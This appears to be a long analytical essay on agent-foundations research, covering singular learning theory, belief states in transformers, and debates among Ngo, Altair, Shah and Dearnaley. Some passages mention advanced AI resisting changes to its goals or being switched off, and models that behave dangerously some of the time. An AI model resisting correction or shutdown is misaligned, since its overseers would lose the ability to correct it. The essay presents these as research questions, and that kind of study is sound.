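In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for beliefs in the language model Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary text, where nobody knows the correct hidden variables. He found 13 groups of internal features that might represent beliefs. In five of them, the combination of features predicted the model's next word better than any single feature did on at least one of two tests. One of the five, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also scored highest when Levinson tried to steer the model's writing. He calls these findings preliminary, and steering worked about as well for some randomly assembled groups as for most of the real ones. The evidence for belief states in ordinary language is therefore still weak, although it is good in controlled processes.

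### Prediction and agency

Suppose a burglar and a guard have the same beliefs about whether a door is locked. If they think it is unlocked, the burglar tries the handle and the guard goes to lock it. Nobody could tell them apart by their beliefs, because the difference is in what they want.

Kosoy's description of an agent includes goals, models of the world and plans that use those models. Shai and colleagues tested a theory of the world models. Their result could still become part of a theory of agency, because an agent with limited information can choose its best action from its belief state alone in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards. But a theory of agency would also have to explain which goals training produces and how the system acts on them. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) is a step towards this, as it looks for belief states in transformers that deal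 with interacting agents.

The experiments also avoid the main difficulty of embedded agency. A network with 64 numbers per layer has plenty of room for a belief about three hidden states, just as Alexei can hold his whole video game in his head. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that a network modelling natural language would have to compress its beliefs, and that they don't know what it would keep. This is the same problem Emmy faces, and in networks researchers can study it by experiment. That supports the weak form of the relevance argument, since an old question from agent foundations applies to networks.

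### The dispute over singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is supposed to help explain why trained networks work on data they haven't seen. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep neural networks. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, measures how much room there is around the best parameter settings.

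For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$, and its loss (its average error) is $w^2$ above the minimum. The loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum when $w$ is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is $w^4$ above the minimum instead, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as wide. In general, the volume of settings with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so a lower $\lambda$ means that more settings have a loss close to the minimum. Here $\lambda$ is 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second.

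Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who developed the theory, proved that for a Bayesian learner with enough data,

$$\text{expected loss on new data} \approx L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\nu$ is a related quantity called the singular fluctuation. In a traditional statistical model that can describe the truth exactly, $\lambda + \nu$ equals the number of parameters. A million parameters and 100,000 examples would then give an extra loss of 10, which is hopeless. But if many parameter settings do the same thing, $\lambda + \nu$ might be only 1,000, and the extra loss would be 0.01. This could explain why a network with far more parameters than examples can still do well.

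Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory leaves out facts needed to predict how neural networks generalise. An engineer could design a model in which a useless, complicated function has the wide $w^4$ valley and a sensible, simple one has the narrow $w^2$ valley. If both fit 10,000 examples equally well, the Bayesian learner will favour the useless function by about ten to one. The theory therefore explains why the learner prefers functions with wide valleys, but not why those functions would be useful in a real network.

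The theory's defenders accepted much of this. In a comment on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one of them distinguished the question of how a network with so many parameters can prefer simpler solutions from the question of why the solutions that real networks prefer suit natural data. The defender said that the theory had largely demystified the first question, but conceded that nobody knows what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, and that answering the second question probably requires knowing this. The defender also conceded that some people at a meeting in Berkeley had wrongly believed the theory had already answered the second question.

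Another defender thought that Skalse should have criticised the theory's supporters instead, since Watanabe had proved his theorems carefully and had made no claims about deep learning in practice. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that Skalse's alternative explanation also concerns learning in singular models, so it could count as part of the same theory. That may be true, but it only widens what the theory's name covers, and Skalse's criticism still applies to the theorems that people had been citing.

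The theorems also describe a Bayesian learner with a very large amount of data, while engineers train networks by gradient descent on a finite amount. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula becomes exact as the data grow without limit, but objects that a network has so many dimensions that the errors on finite data could be enormous, possibly exponential in the number of parameters. Wentworth's telephone theorem had a similar weakness, since it is exact only for an infinite chain. The theory also describes how a Bayesian learner can suddenly come to prefer a different solution as its data increase. Murfet agreed that the link between these changes and sudden changes during training is "not obvious", although he and his colleagues have proposed one.

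Researchers can now estimate learning coefficients in trained networks, but this hasn't settled the question about natural data. UK AISI, which cites work from as late as 2025, still lists it as an open problem whether these estimates can predict when a model's abilities or honesty will suddenly change. A successful prediction would answer much of Skalse's criticism, because people would learn something new about a real network from it.

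Even then, the theory would be about learning in general. One can calculate a learning coefficient for a weather-forecasting model as well as for a system that makes plans. Some researchers hope to extend the theory to agency. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, kave questions Garrett, a researcher who wants to use it to solve value learning. This would need an account of what values are and where they appear in a learner, which Watanabe's theorems don't provide.

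### A change of method

The most obvious objection to the strong form of the relevance argument is that a theory built from today's networks may become useless if companies start building AI differently. This objection is stronger the more closely the theory is tied to one design.

Belief states don't seem closely tied to transformers. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the predicted patterns in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. This is to be expected, because Shai and colleagues derived their prediction from the task of forecasting a sequence, and any system that forecasts the sequence well needs the same information.

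But a change of training task could matter more than a change of design. A system that learns by trial and error to earn a reward needs to keep only the information that helps it do so, and it may lose the rest. Developers already use some training of this kind after a language model has learned to predict text. If it becomes most of the training, the theory of optimal prediction will describe less of what the system learned.

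Singular learning theory would survive many changes of design, since it covers any model in which many settings behave alike. Skalse's complaint was that it achieves this generality by ignoring what makes each model different. A more general theory has a better chance of surviving a new method, but it may reveal less about any particular system. The commenter who wanted theories to fit both language models and AGI partly avoids this problem by treating language models as only one test that a theory has to pass.

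### Whether useful theory also speeds up AI

The more a theory applies to real networks, the more useful it may be to someone who wants to make them more powerful. UK AISI wants to know which learning rate or type of data leads to harmful behaviour. A company could use the same theory to find the settings that produce the most capable model. Shai and colleagues say that understanding language models better would help people improve them, as well as interpret and trust them.

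Ngo's history of the field gives some reason to worry. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed ways to train language models from people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI then reported that people preferred one such model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Ngo thinks this research helped make ChatGPT possible and so brought billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano, who took part in the research, doubts that the training method was very important to ChatGPT's success. Either way, the work was engineering, so it shows that alignment research can speed up AI, but not that theory has done so.

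A commenter on an earlier post in Ngo's series objected that powerful concepts about intelligence would presumably help people build intelligent machines too. Ngo had criticised alignment researchers for advancing AI, but had praised science that produces powerful new concepts. He replied that he had some intuitions about why agent foundations helps alignment much more than it helps AI development, but agreed that he still had to fill a deep gap in his argument.

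He needs more than intuitions to support his reply, especially as he warns elsewhere that researchers can easily convince themselves that their work helps safety more than it helps AI development. He also defended MIRI's approach by arguing that its plan would fail gracefully, since researchers who try to understand agency before building anything, and get nowhere, have not made the world more dangerous. That is a good defence if the research fails, but it is less reassuring if the research succeeds, as the relevance argument requires.

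The objection also applies to the original program. Another commenter recalled that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and said a former employee had told them MIRI was later recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo also understands that MIRI wanted to build AI on agent foundations, though others remember its plans differently. If he is right, MIRI also hoped for a theory that would make powerful AI possible, and the risk was lower mainly because MIRI never found one.

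### Whether language models made the older questions less urgent

One early contributor to agent foundations replied to Ngo that the subject has little to do with aligning the AI systems people are developing now. The contributor had worked out the main result behind a paper on Löbian cooperation, in which programs that can read each other's code use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. He or she loves the subject as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and dislikes seeing people oversell it.

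The remark is somewhat credible because it comes from an enthusiast with no reason to belittle the work. It is also easy to believe about Löbian cooperation, since nobody can read a language model's code and prove how it will behave. But it is a judgement about the older research and current AI, so it doesn't show that belief states are irrelevant, or that Ngo couldn't connect a future theory of agency with neural networks.

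Roger Dearnaley goes further in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) and argues that language models have removed several worries that people had before 2022. Alignment researchers feared that nobody could write down human values precisely enough for a machine, but language models learn a great deal about values from human text. Researchers also feared that an AI's concepts might be so alien that nobody could tell it to make a diamond, but a language model understands the word and can ask which kind of diamond someone wants.

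He also thinks that language models weaken the argument from coherence theorems. Suppose an agent will pay a dollar to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the apple. It ends up with the apple it started with and three dollars less. According to the theorems, an agent that can never lose money in this way must, under certain conditions, act as if it were maximising a single measure of value. Some theorists have therefore expected advanced AI to pursue one fixed goal and resist any attempt to change it.

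According to Dearnaley, a language model is like an actor who can play many characters. Its goals belong to whichever character it is playing, and a prompt can replace that character with another. The new character has no reason to continue the old one's plans, so Dearnaley calls the theorems "no longer a blocker". He would also bring in a trusted character from time to time to check on the others. He thinks a superintelligent model might behave well most of the time and dangerously the rest. He is more hopeful about surviving a model that is misaligned 0.1% of the time than about a single critical attempt with a 0.1% chance of extinction.

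This argument is strongest against the claim that every advanced AI must have one fixed goal. But Dearnaley admits that aligning a model means narrowing its range of characters, which brings it closer to the kind of agent the theorems describe. His comparison also assumes that the dangerous cases stay fairly separate, but if copies of one model go wrong in the same situation, they may all do so at once. Decision theorists in the original research program studied whether copies of a program will make the same choice, and what each should do if it knows this.

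He also points out that an AI could understand human values perfectly and still not care about them. So although language models have made it easier to tell an AI what people want, they don't guarantee that the AI will do it. His argument assumes that superintelligent AI will be a language model, resemble one, or at least use one as a tool. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence may require up to two more advances as important as the transformer.

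Some researchers have changed their plans because they were similarly reassured. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He believes developers can fail several times and learn from their mistakes, because AI has improved smoothly and no new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

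Transformer also quotes three researchers who are less reassured, because the evidence comes from models that people can still mostly check. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said researchers were doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many current methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

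Garriga-Alonso's reasoning depends on people being able to notice each failure before it does too much damage. That becomes harder as models become more capable than the people checking them. Soares and Fallenstein had this situation in mind when they asked how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it couldn't foresee. The good behaviour of today's language models is reassuring about current methods, but it doesn't show how to answer that question.

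## Whether agency has a simple theory, and whether it can be found without experiments

Mathematics can help people understand a successor smarter than themselves only if agency follows rules simple enough for people to discover. Some researchers who want firmer foundations for alignment doubt that such rules exist. Others think they may exist but doubt that anyone can find them without experiments to expose mistakes.

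### Momentum or fitness

Ngo named the dispute about simplicity in September 2018, years before he took up agent foundations himself, when he called the view he doubted "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, an entry in a personal wiki, he defined it as "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists can count an organism's descendants, but no short formula gives its fitness from its other traits, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body, genes and surroundings.

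Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, since brains and neural networks are both messy. He also distrusted extrapolation. We predict other people's everyday behaviour quite well by assuming they have beliefs and goals, and theorists then imagine a vastly more intelligent agent with beliefs and goals of the same kind. Ngo suspected that this was like cavemen using their intuitions about falling rocks to reason about outer space.

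Demski, who then worked at MIRI, replied that rationality was probably closer to fitness, but that this hardly mattered. Biologists find fitness hard to define precisely, but they are still much better off with the theory of evolution than without it. He compared MIRI's researchers to someone telling biologists before Darwin that they should want an explanation of why animals resemble one another.

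Another participant mentioned the Price equation, which shows how a subject can be messy and mathematical at once. Let $z$ be a trait such as beak length and $w$ the number of surviving offspring. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, its average changes in one generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Suppose that half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and leave one chick each, while the other half have 12 mm beaks and leave three. The covariance between beak length and number of chicks is 1. Dividing it by the average number of chicks, 2, shows that the average beak grows by 0.5 mm, from 11 to 11.5. The equation is exact, but it doesn't explain why longer beaks helped, so somebody has to count the chicks.

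Another reply, apparently by Kosoy, distinguished a theory of all possible minds from a description of one mind. It compared the human brain to Africa, one accidental continent among countless others. No simple equation gives Africa's coastline, but physics can be used to describe fairly simply what kinds of continents a planet could have. According to the reply, theorists are looking for the equivalent of that physics for minds.

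A commenter who used to expect a simple theory of agency changed their mind because algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The standard method of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications. A faster method takes about $n^{2.81}$, which for 1,024 rows means about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Later methods bring the exponent down to about 2.4, but they are far more complicated. If matrix multiplication has no simple best method, thinking may not have one either.

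The reply was that a theory can be simple even if the algorithms aren't. Mathematicians might prove what the lowest possible exponent is, or prove that algorithms must become more complicated without limit as they improve. Either would be a theory of how much computation multiplication requires, and there could be a similar theory for intelligence. This is a good answer to the complaint that brains are messy, but it is less helpful for aligning one particular complicated system, just as knowing the lowest exponent doesn't tell a programmer whether her program has a bug. Ngo made a similar point at the time. He thought an abstract theory of intelligence might only yield conclusions like "agents with more computing power do better", which wouldn't make anyone safer. Kosoy's side of the exchange strongly disagreed.

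By 2020 Ngo had restated his doubt more carefully. He now accepted that MIRI was trying to find out what intelligence is, as well as how it behaves. People can learn one before the other; for example, they knew how voltage, resistance and current were related before they knew that a current is a flow of electrons. But he thought MIRI was wrong to look for the answer by studying agents whose intelligence increases without limit. He argued that nobody discovered evolution by imagining a perfectly fit organism that lives forever and has endless offspring. That idea may not even make sense, and he thought the same might be true of perfect rationality. Demski partly agreed, but he objected to Ngo's including logical induction among theories of the perfect reasoner, since its purpose is to describe how a reasoner with limited computing power improves.

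### Whether a theory would be precise enough to use

*Something like realism about rationality* distinguishes Ngo's original doubt from an argument by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who questioned whether a theory of agency, even if one exists, would help anyone align real AI systems.

Shah argued that people can build many layers of technology on a precise theory. Logic gates almost always behave exactly as theory predicts, so a programmer can add two numbers in Python without thinking about the gates, and people can keep adding layers until they have a search engine. A less precise theory supports only conclusions close to it. For example, natural selection implies that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Shah expected theories of agency to remain imprecise. He also thought real AI systems were at least two layers away from such theories, because researchers would have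 to use a theory of agency to change machine learning, and then use machine learning to build AGI.

One participant objected that people have built successful companies and governments on quite imprecise theories of management and liberty. Shah answered that these were only one layer above the theories. The same participant pointed out that a computer keeps working when a few transistors fail, because its designers allowed for some failures, and that people could build on a theory of agency in the same way if its error limits were known. Shah doubted that the limits would be narrow enough to be useful. The dispute about singular learning theory illustrates his worry, since the theory's formula is exact with unlimited data but could be badly wrong for a real network.

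Demski thought that safety requires a different kind of confidence. Someone defending a computer system needs an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than an exact model of every attacker. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If a theorist proves that every agent of a certain kind accepts correction, engineers still have to find out whether the network they have built is an agent of that kind.

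### Ngo's change of mind

Ngo now holds something close to the view he once doubted. In a later comment, he said his position had changed dramatically and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

In 2018 Ngo had argued nearly the opposite. A reader imagined two groups trying to explain how the planets move. One group expects a simple rule and wrongly guesses circles, while the other believes nature is too complicated for any rule. The reader expected the first group's successors to find the answer, because the second group had no reason to keep looking. Ngo replied that planets were a favourable example. He said that sociologists studying what makes people happy can make progress by observing and experimenting, while lovers of simple rules might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

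In 2026 a critic raised a similar worry in a comment on Ngo's retrospective, *What just happened?*. The critic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need absurdly simplified assumptions. Ngo answered that someone could have said this about motion before Newton, life before Darwin, and mathematical thinking before Turing. He also cited expected utility theory and Adam Smith's economics. He thought the greatest theories are so simple that almost nobody can imagine them in advance, which makes it hard to tell a complicated subject from one that people don't yet understand.

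In 2018, Ngo had used evolution to argue the opposite, giving fitness as an example of something that resists formulas. The two views are consistent, because natural selection is a simple idea even though the fitness of a particular finch is a complicated quantity. But Demski had told him something similar years earlier.

Ngo has explained the change only in part. When a reader asked for an account of it, he could only link to the closest thing he had written. In the retrospective, he says that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up about two years ago. His reasons there are mostly about how science works. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a forum post about the retrospective, summarises them as the view that science advances through new concepts that link together and replace an older way of seeing the world.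 Ngo adds that theories found this way often hold far beyond the cases that inspired them. These are good reasons to want a simple theory of agency, but they don't make it more likely that one exists. As evidence that one does, he relies mainly on his list of past successes.

### What the list of successes can support

A commenter on Alex Altair's 2025 essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* argued that we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the rest, an objection that applies to Ngo's list. The commenter thinks the vast majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical use, and that for every neat set of rules that fits our universe there are infinitely many that don't.

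Ngo lists subjects in which scientists have found simple theories, and he acknowledges that other fields have stayed complicated. But nobody can estimate from his examples how likely intelligence is to have a simple theory without some idea of how many fields have stayed complicated and whether intelligence resembles them. If scientists had found simple theories in ten subjects, he could write the same list whether they had looked in 20 subjects or 1,000, although the success rate would be 50% in the first case and 1% in the second.

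The list does answer the critic's own argument, which goes from the messy appearance of intelligence to the absence of a simple theory. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after seeing the mess} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{looks messy} \mid \text{simple theory exists})}{P(\text{looks messy} \mid \text{no simple theory})}.$$

If nearly every subject looks messy until someone understands it, agency would almost certainly look messy whether or not it has a simple theory, so the mess barely changes the odds that it has one. A person who began with odds of one to ten should still be at about one to ten. Ngo's examples are therefore a reason to ignore the mess, which is a much weaker conclusion than that a simple theory exists.

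Repeated failure to find a simple theory of agency would be better evidence against one than messiness is. Another participant argued that people haven't tried enough for the lack of success to count as failure, because only MIRI and a few academics have come close to trying, while vast numbers of people have worked on improving deep learning.

Ngo's examples also differ in precision. Newton's laws predict eclipses to the minute, whereas Darwin's theory doesn't predict which species will appear next, and economists often can't predict next year's prices. If Shah is right that alignment needs a theory precise enough to build on, a theory of agency only as precise as Smith's economics might not be enough. Expected utility theory is closer to agency because it is already a theory of choice, but people often violate it, and researchers disagree about how well it describes advanced AI.

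One defender of foundational research answered the selection objection by saying that most experiments are forgotten too. They also argued that the value of the successes matters as well as their number, since concepts found by mathematical and philosophical thinking account for a very large share of scientific progress. This is a good argument for having some people work on a theory of agency even if the chance of success is 1%, but it gives those people no reason to be confident that their particular theory is right.

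### Altair's account of the research

Even if agency has a simple theory, researchers need some way of recognising it. Altair thinks outsiders find this hard to understand because agent foundations differs from both ordinary science and ordinary mathematics. Scientists look for a theory that fits their observations and then test its predictions, while mathematicians prove theorems from axioms that don't have to describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but he works almost entirely with mathematics because he thinks that being an agent doesn't depend on what the agent is made of.

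He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He says he has never felt that he needed an experiment. Being asked which experiments he plans feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered together a prototype.

His first reason is that powerful agents don't exist yet and building one to study it would probably be fatal, while existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also believes that people already have the facts they need, such as the mathematics of computation and the workings of learning algorithms, and only have to work out what follows from them. Similarly, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, and measuring the pieces wouldn't help to answer that.

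On this account, a correct result needs a valid proof and a definition that captures the right thing. A proof that every corrigible agent lets people switch it off would be of little use if the definition of corrigibility didn't match what people want from such an AI. Altair hopes to find definitions that match real divisions in nature, so that theorems about them help people build safe systems. Until then he relies on his own judgement and conversations with other researchers.

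Some of Altair's historical comparisons support his view. Theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. He also says nuclear physicists got the first reactions mostly right on the first try, but this example is weaker. Before Enrico Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in 1942, they had built and measured a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain one. His other example is cosmology, where researchers can't experiment on the universe but can observe it in great detail. Nuclear physicists and cosmologists both corrected their theories by measuring something safe.

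### Whether such work can discover its own mistakes

In the longest reply to Altair's essay, the commenter who raised the selection objection argued that if no experiment is relevant to a theory, researchers can go on proving theorems forever without discovering that they chose the wrong mathematics. Humans and current AI models are already partly agentic, so ideas can be tested on them. If a theory doesn't apply to either, the commenter saw no reason to trust what it implies about the first AGI.

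The commenter also thought that Altair was missing some facts. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others. Someone who wants to align an AI system needs to know which parts of its behaviour a theory of agents describes well, and reasoning about ideal agents can't settle that. This is a strong point because a theorem doesn't establish whether the theory applies to a given system.

To support the case, the commenter cited a warning by Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, against long chains of abstract reasoning. A rough calculation shows why length matters. If each step is 95% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 steps in a chain are right is

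$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Mathematicians avoid this problem inside a proof because they can check every step until they're almost certain of it. They can't be that certain about a decision to leave out a complication or to define a goal one way instead of another. A theory of agency contains many such decisions, and Leahy's warning applies mainly to them.

A more sympathetic reader thought paper and whiteboards might be enough if agency turned out to be like computation. But agency might be more like biology, where surprising observations guide the mathematics. The reader's example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly with its mass to the power of 3/4. Without measurements, someone might reason that animals lose heat through their skin, and that skin area grows with mass to the power of 2/3. An animal 10,000 times heavier would then use about 460 times as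 much energy, whereas Kleiber's law gives 1,000 times. Theorists derived the 3/4 from the branching networks that carry supplies through the body, but only after it had been found by measurement.

Altair replied that the critic had exaggerated his view. He used "experiments" to mean things like training a network, not all contact with reality, and he can't see such experiments helping with his present work. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions fit the world, and he intends to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. It's reasonable not to test a theory that doesn't exist yet, but it also means that no test can yet show whether those years were well spent.

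Theorists can refute a definition by reasoning alone, so the critic went too far in claiming that they have no way to find mistakes without experiments. Nobody had to build MIRI's proof-searching agent to learn that it would take five dollars when it could have had ten, which is obviously the wrong choice. Such a puzzle can show that a design is bad, but not that real AI systems have anything in common with it.

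### The comparison with string theory

Another of Altair's readers compared agent foundations to string theory, citing criticisms by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. String theory tries to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings, and its effects would mostly appear at energies far beyond any experiment. The reader said that researchers in both fields choose subjects that protect them from testing. String theorists study extreme energies and the very early universe, agent foundations researchers study idealised superintelligent systems, and in this reader's view neither group makes testable predictions about things anyone can observe now or soon.

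An agent foundations researcher answered that the aim is to understand agency in general, with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The researcher also denied that most of the field works by reasoning about ideal superintelligences, and named Garrabrant, Demski, Ngo and Wentworth among those who mostly don't. When the critic asked to see a prediction, someone else offered the prediction that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting the kind of sequences that Solomonoff's ideal predictor is designed for. This person reported that they do, but called the connection with the theory very loose.

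The stated aim is hard to reconcile with Altair's essay. If existing models don't show the phenomenon, a theory of it can't make many testable predictions about them, but if the theory does make such predictions, experiments on those models are relevant to it. Altair could reply that the tests come later, but then he has to expect that near-future systems will be agentic enough to test the theory and still safe enough to study.

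String theorists also know what numbers a successful theory has to produce, an advantage that the comparison leaves out. Physicists have measured the masses of the known particles and the strengths of the forces very precisely. One participant explained that many versions of string theory contain something like the known particles, and that the real test is whether a version gives the measured values, which are hard to calculate. Researchers in agent foundations have no agreed list of measurements that a theory of agency must explain.

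On the other hand, companies are trying hard to build more capable agents, whereas no laboratory is likely to reach the energies that string theorists study. The objection that nobody can test a theory of agency should therefore weaken as those agents appear. This does little to address the concern of Altair, who expects experiments on powerful agents to be fatal by default, but theorists may be able to test more of their ideas on agents too weak to pose that danger.

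### What Turing had to go on

Defenders of theory reply that many important concepts came from reasoning. One commenter on Altair's essay listed Einstein's thought experiments, Galileo's idea of velocity at an instant, information theory and Turing machines, among others. One critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them and repaired or discarded the ones that failed. That is a fair point about relativity, but it is less convincing about Turing's definition of computation, which mathematicians accepted without waiting for anyone to build a computer.

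Altair presents Turing as someone trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Readers, one of them citing Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, replied that in 1936 Turing was trying to solve a problem posed by David Hilbert, which asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement of logic is provable. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is. The correction doesn't undermine Altair's main point, but it shows that Turing had a precise problem to test his definition against. Altair has no comparable problem whose solution everyone would recognise.

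In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. Turing thought about what such a person can do with pencil and paper. She can't reliably tell apart an unlimited number of symbols, because some would look almost the same. She can take in only a few symbols at a glance, so she can't see immediately whether a row contains 15 nines or 16. She can be in only a limited number of states of mind that matter to the calculation, and at each step she changes a small part of the page. A Turing machine has the same limits. It has a fixed list of symbols and states, reads one square of a tape at a time, and follows a rule that determines what it writes and where it moves.

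Turing didn't need a laboratory because everyone who had done long division already knew the facts he needed. Altair claims something similar about agents. He thinks decades of living among people and long discussions with other researchers have given him enough experience of agency to do without experiments.

Agency does have some facts of this kind. An agent has limited time and memory, it is part of the world it acts in, and it shouldn't pay to end up where it started. Demski and Garrabrant began from facts like these when they described Emmy. But people agree less about agency than about long division. Philosophers have argued for decades about what to choose in Newcomb's problem, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a company or a thermostat has goals.

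Corrigibility is even less clear. One of Altair's readers observed that an empty Python window is, in a sense, a corrigible AI, since it does whatever you tell it in Python. The reader felt that this left something out but couldn't say what. Turing would have been in a similar position if he couldn't have said why staring at a page isn't calculating.

The strongest evidence for Turing's definition of computation was that other people's definitions, though built differently, allowed exactly the same calculations. Alonzo Church used a system of rules for rewriting functions, and Emil Post independently described a worker moving along a row of boxes. If each definition had allowed a different set of calculations, mathematicians would have had much less reason to think that any of them captured computation itself.

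Theorists could look for the same evidence about agency without experiments, but so far they don't have it. Kosoy describes an agent in terms of goals, world models and plans, but not survival. Another of Altair's readers suggested that an agent must also actively keep its internal state within the range in which it can survive. A system that planned well but did nothing to preserve itself would be an agent by Kosoy's description but not by the reader's. This difference matters for alignment because people want to know whether an AI system will resist being switched off.

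The long-winded critic therefore has a good reply to the example of Turing. The critic, again drawing on Leahy, points out that many concepts make intuitive sense but only a few, such as computation, have received neat definitions. Comparing agency with computation assumes that agency is one of those few.

People also need experience to learn when a theory matters in practice. Computer scientists often call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. This standard counts an algorithm that takes $10^{100} \times n$ steps as efficient but not one that takes $2^n$ steps, even though the second is faster for every problem up to size 340 and nobody will ever finish running the first. The classification is still a useful guide because the algorithms people find rarely have such enormous constants, and people learned this by using algorithms.

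### The same questions for the older and newer programs

The original program was the most vulnerable to both objections. Its researchers could use puzzles to refute a bad definition, but they had hardly any way to find out whether the problems they studied would occur in real systems. Kosoy's program is only a little less vulnerable. She is also looking for a general theory of intelligent agents, and most of her results so far are theorems, although she would like experiments guided by theory.

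Wentworth's theory depends on the world having simple summaries that different minds will learn, and experiments can support or undermine that claim. He nevertheless spent almost two years on the theory without a major test. The critic of Altair's essay adds that Wentworth later tried to get from theory to a practical product quickly and failed, and that the failure didn't seem to worry him much. The critic is hostile to his work, and one unsuccessful product isn't strong evidence against a hypothesis about concepts. But a theorist who looks for practical tests should decide beforehand what he would conclude from failing one.

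Computational mechanics has done best, because researchers used it to predict a detailed pattern inside trained networks and then found that pattern. They could do this because optimal sequence prediction, like computation, has an exact definition, and they didn't have to define a goal or decide what counts as an agent. The newer research most closely tied to experiments has therefore avoided much of the dispute about whether agency is simple by studying prediction instead.

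Changing the mathematics doesn't by itself bring a theory closer to experiment. Altair gave up decision theory for dynamical systems and the theory of computation, but his critics made the same complaints about his work that others had made about MIRI's.

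## Whether the aim of deconfusion survived

MIRI cared more about deconfusion than about logic, and researchers can change their mathematics without changing their aim. People who agree that logic was the wrong tool can therefore still disagree about whether later researchers kept MIRI's aim.

### What MIRI meant by deconfusion

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) defined deconfusion as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example is infinity. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused too.

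Georg Cantor's ideas from the late nineteenth century clear this up. Two collections are the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. If you add eight new items to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, you can put the new items in places 1 to 8 and move every old number $n$ to place $n+8$. Each item then has its own place, with no places left over, so the larger collection is the same size as the original.

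Subtraction works differently. If you take every number away, nothing is left. If you take away only the numbers above 8, eight are left, and if you take away the even numbers, infinitely many are left. In each case you removed infinitely many numbers from infinitely many, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value, and the step that led to 8 = 0 was meaningless.

At twenty, Soares was far less capable than Cantor, but he had learned the concepts and no longer made the mistake. He thinks deconfusion is valuable because people can pass it on in this way. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to record what he understood about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later put it into a few equations.

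Soares thought conversations about AI had improved in the same way since 1998. Back then, people sometimes argued that nothing could be dangerously smarter than humans because humans are Turing-complete, meaning a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation. That is true, but the argument ignores whether the person could finish in time for the result to matter. Someone working through a modern chess program by hand might not finish the first move in her lifetime.

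He didn't expect machine learning researchers to use MIRI's theories. Logical induction excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now somebody could. He also expected much of the work to happen in sequence, because people can't clear up some confusions until they have dealt with others.

On this account, deconfusion doesn't have to be done with logic, or even with pencil and paper. The engineering-heavy project that MIRI began in 2017 had the same purpose, and its researchers built software to test their intuitions, so a theorist who takes up experiments hasn't necessarily given up the aim.

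Much of this debate takes place on the forum LessWrong, whose entry *Deconfusion* gives the term two meanings. The narrow one is the branch of alignment research that Soares described, and the broad one covers any subject. People outside MIRI can pursue deconfusion about agents and AI without sharing MIRI's choice of problems.

### Soares's question and how to apply it

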